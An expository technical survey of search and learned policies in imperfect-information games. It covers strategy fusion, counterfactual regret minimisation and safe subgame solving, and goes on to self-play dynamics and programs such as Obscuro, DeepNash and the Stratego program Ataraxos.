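In chess, both players see the whole board, so a program can search forward from the current position and ignore every other position the game might have reached. Poker players hide their cards, so each player has to act the same way in all the positions that look alike to them. Game theorists call such a group of positions an *information set*.

Hidden information changes what a move is worth. When a poker player with two kings makes a large bet, the bet's value depends on whether the opponent calls, which should depend on how often the player would make the same bet with a weak hand. Kubíček and Lisý (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*, point out that a program that searched only the positions in which it holds two kings would in effect show them to the simulated opponent. The program therefore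 has to work out what it would do with every hand that fits the public record, including hands it knows it doesn't hold.

### Sampling the hidden cards

A simpler method deals the unseen cards at random, searches the resulting game as if everyone could see all the cards, and averages the results over many deals. Ian Frank and David Basin described two errors in this method in a 1998 study of computer bridge.

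*Strategy fusion* is the error of assuming that a player can act differently in situations it cannot tell apart. Suppose a player can either take $0.50 or guess which side of a hidden fair coin is up, winning $1 if right and losing $1 if wrong. A search that samples the coin's side and then picks the best move for each sample will always pick the correct guess. It therefore values guessing at $1 and ranks it above taking the $0.50, although guessing earns nothing on average.

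*Non-locality* means that the right choice at a position can depend on parts of the game that don't follow from it. Opponents know their own cards and steer the game accordingly. If they usually fold weak hands, the ones who stay in hold better cards than a random deal would give them. Sampling more deals makes the averages more precise, but it corrects neither error.

Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, tested sampled search at gin rummy, in which players collect sets and runs of cards. Their program re-dealt the unseen cards before each simulated game, or rollout. Against a fixed, rule-based expert, it won 10% of games with 10 rollouts per move, 17% with 30, 21% with 60 and 26% with 120. A version that could see the hidden cards won 41% with 10 rollouts and 85% with 120.

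The 59-percentage-point gap at 120 rollouts overstates the value of the hidden information itself, because seeing the cards also removes strategy fusion. Kelidari and colleagues attribute the fair search's weakness to strategy fusion, but they did not test its effect separately. The fair search also dealt the unseen cards uniformly, so it ignored what the opponent's draws and discards revealed. It was still improving at 120 rollouts, so a larger budget might have helped.

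A small trained network did better than the fair search. It beat the expert in 34% of games and took about 0.0003 seconds per move, compared with one or two seconds for the search with 60 rollouts. The 34% is slightly inflated because the researchers selected that version of the network by its results against the same expert, but their trained networks also won 66% to 69% of their games against the 60-rollout search itself. Giving a network the opponent's hand as an extra input during training and play did not help, apparently because the network could not work out how to use it. It won 24.7% of games with the extra input and 25.5% without it.

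### The coin-toss game

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a small zero-sum game to show why a program cannot solve part of a hidden-information game without considering the rest of the game. Player 1 sees the result of a fair coin toss and player 2 does not. Player 1 can sell the coin, for a gain of $0.50 if it landed heads or a loss of $0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise player 2 guesses how the coin landed, and player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

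Let $q$ be the probability that player 2 guesses heads. Allowing the guess earns player 1 an average of $1-2q$ with heads and $2q-1$ with tails. Player 1 can compare these amounts with the sale prices and take the better option for each coin, which gives an average of

$$\tfrac12\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\;1-2q\big)+\tfrac12\max\!\big(-\tfrac12,\;2q-1\big)=\big|\,q-\tfrac14\,\big|.$$

Player 2 should therefore guess heads a quarter of the time, which limits player 1 to an average of $0. Player 2 cannot do better, because player 1 can always average $0 by selling every coin. For any other $q$, the formula gives player 2's exploitability. For example, if player 2 guesses heads half the time, it loses an average of $0.25 per game to an opponent who sells the coin whenever it lands heads and lets player 2 guess whenever it lands tails.

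If heads sold for −$0.50 and tails for +$0.50, player 2 should instead guess heads three-quarters of the time. The payoffs for guessing are the same in both versions, so a program that searched only from player 2's guess onward could not determine which version it was playing.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

One approach is to solve the whole game at once. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, does this by simulating two players who improve against each other over many rounds. In each round, CFR calculates the *regret* of every action at every information set, which is how much more the action would have earned than the player's current strategy. It weights this regret by the probability that chance and the opponent's choices would lead to that information set if the player were trying to reach it, then adds the result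 to the action's total from earlier rounds. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their total regrets, ignoring any action whose total is negative.

Suppose both players in the coin-toss game start by choosing evenly between their options. Allowing a guess is then worth 0 to player 1, who regrets not selling heads and selling tails. In the second round, player 1 sells every heads and allows a guess on every tails. Player 2 now regrets guessing heads, and guesses tails in the third round. That makes it profitable for player 1 to allow guesses on heads, and the strategies keep shifting. Player 2's *average* strategy over all rounds approaches the correct one, guessing heads a quarter of the time. The average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game of this kind in which players remember what they have seen.

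CFR can get close to equilibrium on a small game. Kelidari and colleagues used it to solve Leduc hold'em, a form of poker with a six-card deck, and measured an exploitability of 0.026. For comparison, a random player loses about 0.78 per game to that solution. Full-size poker is much harder. Brown and Sandholm report that researchers had essentially solved two-player *limit* Texas hold'em, which fixes the bet sizes and has about $10^{13}$ decision points. The no-limit version has about $10^{161}$.

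For games of that size, a program first solves a simplified version, which might allow only a few bet sizes or treat similar hands as identical. The resulting strategy for the full game is called a *blueprint*. During play, the program can use *subgame solving* to compute a better strategy for the rest of the game.

### Safe and unsafe subgame solving

The most obvious form of subgame solving assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. Suppose player 1's blueprint in the coin-toss game lets player 2 guess three-quarters of the time when the coin is heads and half the time when it is tails. The coin is then heads in 60% of the cases where player 2 guesses, so the search produces a strategy of always guessing heads. But player 1 can respond by always selling when the coin is heads and letting player 2 guess only when it is tails.

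In Brown and Sandholm's example, player 2's blueprint guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which costs $1. This strategy already has an exploitability of 0.5, and the search raises it to 0.75. Brown and Sandholm call this kind of solving *unsafe*, though they say it sometimes works well in practice.

Search can produce a strategy that an opponent can exploit completely, even when it starts from an exact equilibrium blueprint and a correct belief. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example based on matching pennies. Player 1 wins 1 if both players choose heads, 2 if both choose tails and nothing if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads two-thirds of the time. If player 1 searches on the assumption that player 2 plays this way, both options earn an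 average of two-thirds, so the search can return either one. If it returns "always heads", player 2 can switch to tails and player 1 wins nothing.

A *safe* method guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. *Resolving*, which Burch, Johanson and Bowling proposed in 2014, does this by adding an imaginary choice at the start of the subgame. The opponent can either enter the subgame or leave with the amount it could have earned there against the blueprint. In the coin-toss game, those amounts are $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. The solution gives player 1 no more than these amounts, because player 2 could hold player 1 to them by keeping the blueprint.

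This only stops player 2's strategy from getting worse, so resolving could return the blueprint unchanged, including its pointless forfeits. A variant called *Maxmargin* tries to improve on the blueprint by maximizing the smallest reduction in the opponent's payoff across the hands the opponent might hold. In the example, Maxmargin guesses heads five-eighths of the time, which lowers player 1's payoff by $0.25 with either coin.

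Brown and Sandholm improved on both methods by accounting for what the opponent gave up to reach the subgame. With heads, player 1 could have sold the coin for $0.50. Letting player 2 guess instead was worth $0 against the blueprint, so that choice was a gift of $0.50 to player 2. Player 2 can therefore let player 1 earn up to $0.50 more with heads without becoming more exploitable overall, which leaves more room to improve against tails. Brown and Sandholm call this method *Reach* subgame solving. The table shows each method's result in the example, using the sale prices above.

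| Player 2's method | How often it guesses heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 (forfeits 1/4) | 0.5 |
| Unsafe solving | Always | 0.75 |
| Resolving | 1/2 to 3/4 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| Maxmargin with the Reach correction | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 1/4 | 0 |

A program must also avoid returning the same gift twice. Suppose that, before player 2 guesses, a public coin flip sends the players to one of two identical subgames. Letting player 1 earn $1 more with heads in one subgame costs $0.50 on average, which uses up the gift. If the program does this in whichever subgame it reaches, its strategy effectively gives up the extra $1 in both, and the average cost is $1. The program must therefore divide the gift between the subgames, even though it plays only one of them in each game.

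### Poker programs and public beliefs

Two poker programs made these ideas well known in 2017. DeepStack reached expert level at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em by solving a new subgame at every decision, searching to a limited depth and using neural networks to estimate what would happen after that. Libratus combined a blueprint with the safe methods that Brown and Sandholm describe, and became the first program to defeat top human players at this game. When an opponent made a bet that was missing from the blueprint's simplified game, Libratus could solve a new subgame that included it. The two programs' results against human players do not measure their exploitability.

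A search that stops early must estimate the value of the positions where it stops. In chess, one number per position is enough. With hidden information, the value also depends on what the players believe. In the coin-toss game, if player 2 believes that the coin is heads with probability $b$, player 2 guesses the more likely side and player 1 earns an average of $-|2b-1|$. Letting player 2 guess is therefore worth 0 to player 1 when $b$ is one half, and −1 when player 2 is certain.

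ReBeL, a program that Noam Brown and colleagues published in 2020, searches over *public beliefs*. A public belief is the set of probabilities that someone who knows both players' policies, but sees only the public actions, would give to each possible set of private cards. Since both players can work out this belief, the program can treat it as a position both players can see, as in chess. Kelidari and colleagues note that this kind of search avoids strategy fusion. The search computes one strategy that covers every hand, so it cannot make plans that depend on cards the player doesn't see.

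Even with the right belief, player 2 cannot work out how often to make each guess. In the coin-toss equilibrium, player 1 allows a guess equally often on heads and tails, so $b$ is one half and both guesses look equally good. ReBeL therefore plays the strategy from a randomly chosen round of its solver, which brings its average behaviour close to equilibrium.

### Fog of War chess

Standard versions of these methods consider every position consistent with the players' *common knowledge*, meaning what everyone knows, what everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. In two-player Texas hold'em, there are at most $1{,}326 \times 1{,}225$, or about 1.6 million, combinations of private hands, few enough for a computer to hold in memory.

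*Fog of War* chess hides much more. Players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) considers a game in which the pawns have locked together and each side shuffles its other pieces around its first three ranks. Each side can arrange those pieces in about 2 billion ways, for about $4 \times 10^{18}$ combinations in total. Common knowledge also rules out surprisingly few positions. In one example, a chain of nine steps links two very different positions, each reached after two moves per side. At each step, at least one player could confuse the position with the next one in the chain.

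Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, uses *knowledge-limited* subgame solving. It drops a position if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled that position out. It keeps the other positions that the opponent might consider possible, even those Obscuro has ruled out itself. This lets it bluff. In one game, it captured on a defended square with an unprotected bishop. The opponent could not see whether Obscuro's queen protected the bishop, so recapturing would have risked the opponent's own queen.

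Before each move, Obscuro lists every position the game could be in, about 17,000 on average, and samples a few hundred of them. It adds these to the tree it kept from its previous search. It then improves both players' strategies with a version of CFR while expanding the tree where either player might want to go. The chess engine Stockfish scores each new position as if both players could see the whole board. Finally, Obscuro picks a move at random from up to three of the most likely candidates.

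Obscuro scored 85% over 1,000 games against the best earlier program and won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength. It also beat the top-ranked human player 16–4. In the matches against people, it ran on an ordinary desktop computer. Stockfish's evaluation contributed a lot, but when Zhang and Sandholm replaced it with a crude count of material and visible squares, Obscuro still scored 55% against the earlier program.

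Nobody can compute how exploitable Obscuro is in the full game. Within the tree it had searched, the players could typically have gained only about half a pawn by changing strategy, but that figure excludes every position Obscuro had dropped or never sampled. The top human player could study the first ten games overnight before playing the other ten, so the match was a limited test of whether an opponent can learn to beat Obscuro.

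Obscuro also limits how much it randomises among its moves, and often plays its top choice with certainty. It scored 70% against a version of itself that randomised more freely, probably because the limit filters out moves that the solver had not finished evaluating. However, Zhang and Sandholm explain that an opponent who knew a deterministic player's strategy would in effect be playing ordinary chess, with every piece visible.

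Zhang and Sandholm give an example in which knowledge-limited solving leaves a program worse off than its blueprint. Their 2021 paper, *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, describes several ways to make the method safe, such as writing each new solution back into the blueprint. Even without these precautions, the method always reduced exploitability in their tests on medium-sized games. They also prove that if a program uses the method at every decision, no equilibrium strategy can exploit the result, so an opponent can exploit it only with a strategy that is itself exploitable.

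That earlier method kept some of the program's own choices fixed, at positions that the program knew were not the real one but that the opponent might think were. Obscuro recalculates those choices, and it won 58% of the points against a version that did not. Obscuro also has no blueprint for the full game, only the strategy left over from its previous search. A guarantee of doing no worse than such a rough strategy would mean little, so Obscuro may have lost little by giving it up.

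### Learned models and training during play

Obscuro needs the rules of the game and enough memory to list every position it might be in. Kubíček and Lisý's program, LAMIR, learns a model of the game from experience and sorts each player's possible information sets into a limited number of groups. They tested it on a version of *Goofspiel* in which players secretly bid cards for prizes and learn only who won each round. With 15 cards, more than $10^{18}$ states can be consistent with the public information. LAMIR used 20 groups per player and looked one round ahead, so its search tree had at most about 90,000 positions.

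LAMIR won between 54% and 80% of its games against a policy trained by self-play on the same number of games, depending on the size of the game and how LAMIR grouped the information sets. Kubíček and Lisý measured exploitability on smaller games, including five-card Goofspiel. With enough groups, LAMIR was less exploitable than the policy it trained alongside its model. It remained exploitable even when every information set had its own group, mainly because the model made small errors in predicting rewards.

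Grouping can also discard information the program once had, in which case CFR may not converge to an equilibrium. LAMIR's model cannot represent chance events, so it is a poor fit for games such as poker.

Kubicek and colleagues' program searches without an explicit tree. At each decision, it copies its trained network and continues training the copy on games simulated from the current situation. A second network proposes hidden states to start from. To make the training safe, a small temporary network makes the imaginary choice that resolving gives the opponent, which is whether to enter the subgame or leave. The program discards all the changes after each game because improvements for one situation can make the network worse in others.

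They also study an unsafe version, which has no imaginary choice but penalises the copy for moving away from the original strategy. If the original strategies have exploitability $\varepsilon$, the penalty has strength $\eta$ and no payoff is larger than $R$, then training to convergence on the whole game gives an exploitability of at most

$$\varepsilon + R\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $R = 1$ and $\eta = 0.2$ (the strength they used), the limit is about 0.46. This is a weak guarantee, and training separately on different subgames can exceed the limit.

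Kubicek and colleagues measured exploitability on small versions of Goofspiel, poker and Battleship, using blueprints from early, middle and late in training. Every method they tried improved the weak blueprints, and the safe method improved them most. But the safe method seemed to make the strongest blueprints for Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em slightly more exploitable. Safety requires an exact solution, but the program had only a few seconds per decision and noisy payoff estimates. A designer with a strong blueprint may therefore lose a little by searching, even with a method that is safe in theory.

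The only way to compare programs on larger games was to play them against each other. A program that trained during play won over 80% of its Battleship games against a blueprint given the same extra computing time. The unsafe versions often did better than the safe one in these matches, where the opponent did not try to exploit them.

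## Training a policy that acts without search

A designer can also do all the heavy computation before the first game and give the agent a policy that responds immediately. This is tempting in games with a lot of hidden information, because search has so many possible situations to consider. Researchers argued about whether it could work decades before anyone trained a strong network to do it.

### The argument over universal plans

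Early planning programs took a starting state and a goal and produced a list of actions, which could become useless as soon as something unexpected happened. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed working out a *universal plan*, which contains a suitable reaction to every situation the robot might meet. The world's behaviour determines which part of the plan the robot uses, so the plan can even allow for sabotage.

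At about the same time, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots should do without the detailed internal models that planners relied on. He built robots from simple layers of behaviour that linked sensors closely to motors. He rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals. Critics thought he rejected models of any kind, but the historical review *Intelligence without Representation*, named after one of his papers, quotes his reply that a robot can have partial models of the world.

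In 1989, Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected that universal plans would be far too large. A robot with $n$ independent yes-or-no sensors can meet $2^n$ situations. Even if the plan only has to say whether to act, there are $2^{2^n}$ possible plans. Ginsberg then counted the circuits that could store a plan. With $g$ logic gates and $a$ outputs, there are at most

$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+a}.$$

For 20 sensors, there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ plans but only about $2^{24{,}000}$ circuits with 1,000 gates and one output. Almost every plan therefore needs a much larger circuit, and the required size grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Ginsberg concluded that an agent has to do some of its thinking when it acts. He accepted that approximate plans suit fast tasks such as video games, and that an agent can prepare for all reasonably likely contingencies.

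In one of his examples, a person is stacking two blocks, and another agent, a baby, moves the first block whenever the person goes to fetch the second. After a couple of failures, the person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. The right choice depends on details such as whose baby it is, which anyone writing a universal plan would have had to foresee.

In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the count applies to arbitrary functions, whereas real tasks have structure. The same argument would prove that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Ginsberg had doubted that a universal plan could stack nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake", since the blocks have over 362,880 arrangements. Chapman's program Blockhead copied stacks in a world of 45 blocks, which have about $10^{56}$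 arrangements, using a circuit of 152 gates and a visual system that kept markers on a few relevant blocks. The program ignored the other blocks.

Blockhead only partly answers Ginsberg. The markers are a form of memory, so the program does more than look up its current sensor readings. The visual system also read the blocks' positions directly from the simulator, which avoided most of the difficulty of vision. Chapman admitted that Pengi, the video-game player he built with Phil Agre, could not recognize certain kinds of new situations.

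Jonsson and Backstrom's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* later made the trade-off precise by proving that, for some planning problems, no universal plan can be small, fast and certain to reach the goal whenever that is possible. The proof assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of complexity classes, does not collapse, as most theorists believe. Dropping the size or speed requirement makes the problem easy, because a huge table can give quick answers and a small program with unlimited time can plan afresh before every action. The theorem applies only to plans that never fail, and a designer may accept one that fails rarely.

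### Networks instead of tables

A network uses the same numbers in every situation, and training adjusts those numbers, so what the network learns from one position also changes its response to similar ones. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues tested how far this generalization extends. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on positions from 10 million games, using about 15 billion estimates by the chess engine Stockfish of how good individual moves were. During play, the network rates each legal move and the program picks the highest-rated one, without simulating any replies.

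The network reached a rating of 2,895 against people in fast games on the Lichess server, but only 2,299 against other programs. The two pools of players differ, so the ratings aren't strictly comparable. The network also sometimes failed to finish off games it was winning, which probably hurt its rating more against programs, because they play on in lost positions that people tend to resign. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), Monroe and Chalmers report that their newer network matches this standard of play with about a thirtieth of the computation, thanks to a better way of representing the relations between squares.

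These networks still depended on search for their training, because Stockfish had searched the positions they learned from. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) described universal plans similarly, as stored reactions that use more memory to save time. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguished plans that cover every situation from those that mainly store the results of earlier planning. A searchless chess network also stores the results of earlier search, and it can respond to positions it has never seen.

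A policy that acts without search may respond badly to positions unlike those in its training data. Ginsberg pointed out that moving one chess piece by a single square can change which move is best, so similar positions may need different moves. Random testing might seldom find these errors, but an opponent can look for them and steer the game towards them, as attacks on trained Go programs have shown.

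### Why self-play goes in circles

If there is no strong program to learn from, a policy usually trains by *self-play*, which means playing copies or earlier versions of itself. The simplest method makes an action more likely if it does well against the current policy. In games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, this can make the policy cycle through strategies without settling on one.

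Take rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the current policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $r$, $p$ and $s$, then rock earns $s-p$ against it, paper earns $r-s$ and scissors earns $p-r$. Let $Q(a)$ be what action $a$ earns. A simple update multiplies the probability of each action by $1+Q(a)$:

$$x_{\text{new}}(a) = x(a)\,\big[1 + Q(a)\big].$$

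Suppose the policy starts with 50% rock and 25% each of paper and scissors. Against this policy, paper earns 0.25, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. The first update therefore raises paper to 31%, lowers scissors to 19% and leaves rock at 50%. The table shows how the policy changes if training continues.

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | Paper | 0.25 |
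| 5 | 11% | 63% | 25% | Scissors | 0.52 |
| 9 | 11% | 6% | 83% | Rock | 0.77 |
| 14 | 95% | 1% | 4% | Paper | 0.92 |

Exploitability more than triples over the course of the table, and the starting policy breaks even against the last one. A designer who tests new versions only against recent ones will miss this and see steady progress, because each policy beats the one above it on average. Smaller updates slow the drift away from the equilibrium, but even with infinitely small updates the policy circles the equilibrium without getting closer. An opponent who knows where in the cycle training stopped can work out how to exploit the policy.

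### Averages, regularised updates and populations

One remedy is to use the average of all the policies from training. In the example, the average of the starting policy and the next 13 is 31% rock, 28% paper and 41% scissors. The best response to this average earns only 0.13. Counterfactual regret minimisation also relies on averaging to approach an equilibrium.

In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) write that averaging is difficult with neural networks. An exact average requires storing every version of the network. Neural fictitious self-play instead trains a second network to imitate the average of past best responses, but the imitation introduces errors.

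Perolat and colleagues instead change the learning process so that the latest policy itself approaches equilibrium. Their method, *Regularised Nash Dynamics*, penalises a player for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{reg}}$. Apart from a matching term for the opponent's penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum, the player's reward for action $a$ becomes

$$r(a) - \eta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{reg}}(a)},$$

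where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reward now depends on the policy as well as the action, so the designer has deliberately created a policy-dependent environment. The same kind of update that goes in circles in the ordinary game settles at a single point in this one. That point is not yet an equilibrium of the original game, so the method makes it the new reference policy and repeats the process.

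Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, using $\eta = 0.2$ and a reference policy that chooses heads 99.9% of the time. In the first round, learning settles with the predictor guessing heads 90% of the time and the planner playing heads 26% of the time. These policies become the references for the second round, which gives about 47% for the predictor and 39% for the planner. A third round gives about 48% and 50%. A stronger penalty makes each round settle faster but keeps the result closer to the reference, so the method may need more rounds.

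*Magnetic mirror descent* penalises two kinds of movement at each update:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first penalty pulls the policy towards a fixed "magnet" $\rho$, such as choosing uniformly at random. The second limits the size of each step, with a larger $\eta$ allowing larger steps. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\eta = 1$ and a uniform magnet, five updates take the rock-paper-scissors policy from its original starting point to 30% rock, 37% paper and 33% scissors. The best response to this policy earns 0.07, compared with 0.52 after five of the simple updates.

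The method looks better in this example than it would in most games because the magnet happens to be the equilibrium. In most games, a constant pull towards uniform play would leave the policy short of equilibrium, so the designer has to weaken the pull during training. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) reduce both the pull and the size of the updates over time. When they weakened the pull too quickly, the policy improved fast at first, but then lost most of its randomness, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

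A designer can also train a population of policies. The *policy-space response oracles* method starts with a small population, plays its members against each other and computes an equilibrium of the resulting payoff table, which assigns each member a probability. It then trains a best response to opponents drawn with those probabilities, adds it to the population and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the method adds paper. The equilibrium is then to play paper every time, so the method adds scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. Perolat and colleagues note that in larger games the method may need an exponential number of policies, and that training each best response takes a long time.

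AlphaStar, which beat top players at the real-time strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, used a related method. Its developers trained several agents at once against a changing mixture of current and past policies, which they called a league. Some of the agents were *exploiters*, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and the main agents then trained against these attacks. AlphaStar also learned from human games, so its results do not show what the league could have achieved alone. Exploiters can also miss weaknesses.

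### DeepNash and Stratego

The best-known example of playing a hidden-information game without search is DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Players learn an opposing piece's rank only when it fights. Each player has about $10^{66}$ possible arrangements, compared with about $10^3$ possible pairs of cards in Texas hold'em, so Perolat and colleagues judged existing search methods impractical.

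DeepNash learned entirely by self-play, using Regularised Nash Dynamics. It has no explicit model of what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. Its network takes in the board, the possible identities of each piece based on the moves so far, and the last 40 moves, and returns a probability for each action. During play, extra rules filter very unlikely moves and obvious mistakes out of the network's output.

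DeepNash learned to arrange its pieces and to move them in the same training process, so it could coordinate the two. It can produce billions of different arrangements. It usually surrounds its flag with bombs but occasionally does not, which makes the flag harder to find. In one game, it did not use its 9 to capture a 6, probably because the fight would have revealed the 9. In another, it chased an 8 with a weak scout as if the scout were its strongest piece, and the opponent lost a spy trying to capture the scout.

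DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs. In April 2022, it played on the online platform Gravon for two weeks and won 42 of the 50 games that counted, or 84%. This put it third in both the platform's 2022 and all-time rankings.

Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, argue that this result overstates DeepNash's strength. Most players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also did not know they were facing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to search for weaknesses they could use again in later games.

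At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, a win rate of 68%. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Both results come from small samples, but the second seems a better guide to how well DeepNash plays against experts who know what they are playing. Sokota and colleagues asked to play their program against DeepNash, and DeepMind replied that its code no longer worked.

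DeepNash's limits may come more from its training than from its lack of search. Sokota and colleagues' network, playing without search, won 50-game series against three of the world's top four players of Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side. These three players knew that the network would not adapt to them.

### Driving by self-play

Driving differs from these games because the other agents usually share the goal of avoiding a crash. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without recordings of human drivers. Copies of one policy controlled all the traffic. The researchers varied each copy's vehicle and how much weight it gave to different goals so that the copies would behave differently.

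The trained policy had the best results at the time on three driving benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and one based on Waymo's recordings. Some strong nuPlan entries simulate several candidate paths and choose the best-scoring one, so the nuPlan result is evidence that a policy without search can compete with planners. In simulation, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents.

Copies that train together in self-play can also settle on a habit that other drivers don't share, such as always passing on the left in a narrow street. Tests on recorded traffic can catch some of these habits. But the other vehicles in the benchmarks mostly replay recordings or follow simple rules, and none learn from repeated encounters with the policy. The results therefore don't show what would happen if human drivers discovered that cars using the policy always yield.

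### Whether these policies look ahead

A network can do something like planning internally without running a search program. The clearest evidence comes from the Sokoban-playing network that Bush and colleagues studied, in which altering the internal plans changed the moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examined Leela Chess Zero's network. In positions with a single clear best line, a simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy. The squares involved in those future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's output.

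Predicting an agent's moves from its internal state is weaker evidence that it plans. Chung and colleagues' predictions improved moderately when they used DRC's hidden state, which might mean that the state contains a plan, or just that it represents the position in a form that is easier to learn from. They also got a moderate improvement from IMPALA, which does not seem to plan, so the second explanation could account for both results. They also tested whether the hidden states helped predict if the agent would step on a randomly marked square. Neither network's hidden state helped, probably because the mark did not affect the reward, so training did little to make the networks represent it.

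These networks are still reactive in that they run no explicit search when choosing an action. Any look-ahead inside them is also less flexible than a search program. A network like Leela's does the same amount of computation for easy and hard moves. DRC can use extra rounds of computation, but a designer still cannot directly replace its assumptions about the other agents. If a network predicts an opponent's replies, they are presumably the replies that were common in its training games.

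### What a fixed policy gains and gives up

The most obvious gain is speed. In the gin rummy tests, a trained network beat the sampled search while choosing each move several thousand times faster. A trained policy can also learn how often to bluff across the whole game, since training adjusts its early and late decisions together. Search from a single position has to take the earlier decisions as given, which is why safe subgame solving needs so many extra safeguards.

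A policy that acts without search mainly loses flexibility, because it may need retraining when the rules or the other agents change. It also cannot use extra computation on an unfamiliar position. Ginsberg raised this objection to approximate plans, and neither larger networks nor better self-play removes it.

Training can also be expensive, though the cost depends heavily on the method. DeepNash played about 5.5 billion games against itself, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that its training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. They trained their own Stratego networks for less than $8,000.

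## Adding search to a trained policy

A designer can add search to a trained policy during play. The program then examines its current position and adjusts the policy's probabilities for that one decision. The easiest way to simulate the other players is to have the trained policy play their moves too, but the program may then choose moves that work well against its own network and badly against anyone else.

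Ataraxos, the Stratego program that Sokota and colleagues built, reduces this risk by penalising the search for departing from the trained policy.

### How Ataraxos chooses a move

Ataraxos has a move network, which gives a probability for each legal move and estimates how the game will end. It also has a belief network, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from what the player has seen. The belief network learned from games that the finished policy played against itself, with every piece's identity recorded.

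Before each move, the program takes five steps:

1. It samples possible sets of identities for the opponent's hidden pieces from the belief network. It draws about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves, so a position with 20 legal moves gets about 50 samples.
2. It plays out each legal move under each sample. The move network chooses the next 39 moves for both sides.
3. It averages the network's estimates of the result at the end of these playouts, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. This gives a value for each legal move.
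4. It shifts the move network's probabilities towards the moves with higher values.
5. It draws its move at random from the new probabilities.

This takes about 1.26 seconds per move on one H100 graphics processor. Ataraxos does not search when it arranges its pieces at the start.

The move network receives only the information available to the player to move, so the playouts avoid strategy fusion. The search also computes probabilities only for the position Ataraxos is actually in, whereas subgame solving has to cover the other positions the opponent considers possible. However, the values always describe play against a copy of Ataraxos, whoever the real opponent is.

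### The penalised update

Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the trained policy's probability for move $a$, and $Q(a)$ the value from the playouts. Leaving out one small term, the search chooses the new policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The first sum is the expected value of the new policy. The second is the KL measure of how far it has moved from the trained policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the solution uses a Lagrange multiplier $\mu$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

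$$Q(a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \beta - \mu = 0.$$

Since $\beta$ and $\mu$ are the same for every move, this means that

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the network gives two moves 50% each, their values differ by 0.02 (equivalent to turning one loss into a win every 100 games), and $\beta = 0.02$. The update multiplies the odds of the better move by $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the probabilities become about 73% and 27%. If the network had given the better move only 5%, the update would raise it to 12.5%. With a value difference of 0.1, the update would raise it from 5% to 89%.

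With a very large $\beta$, the program just follows its network. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the move with the highest value gets all the probability, however small its lead.

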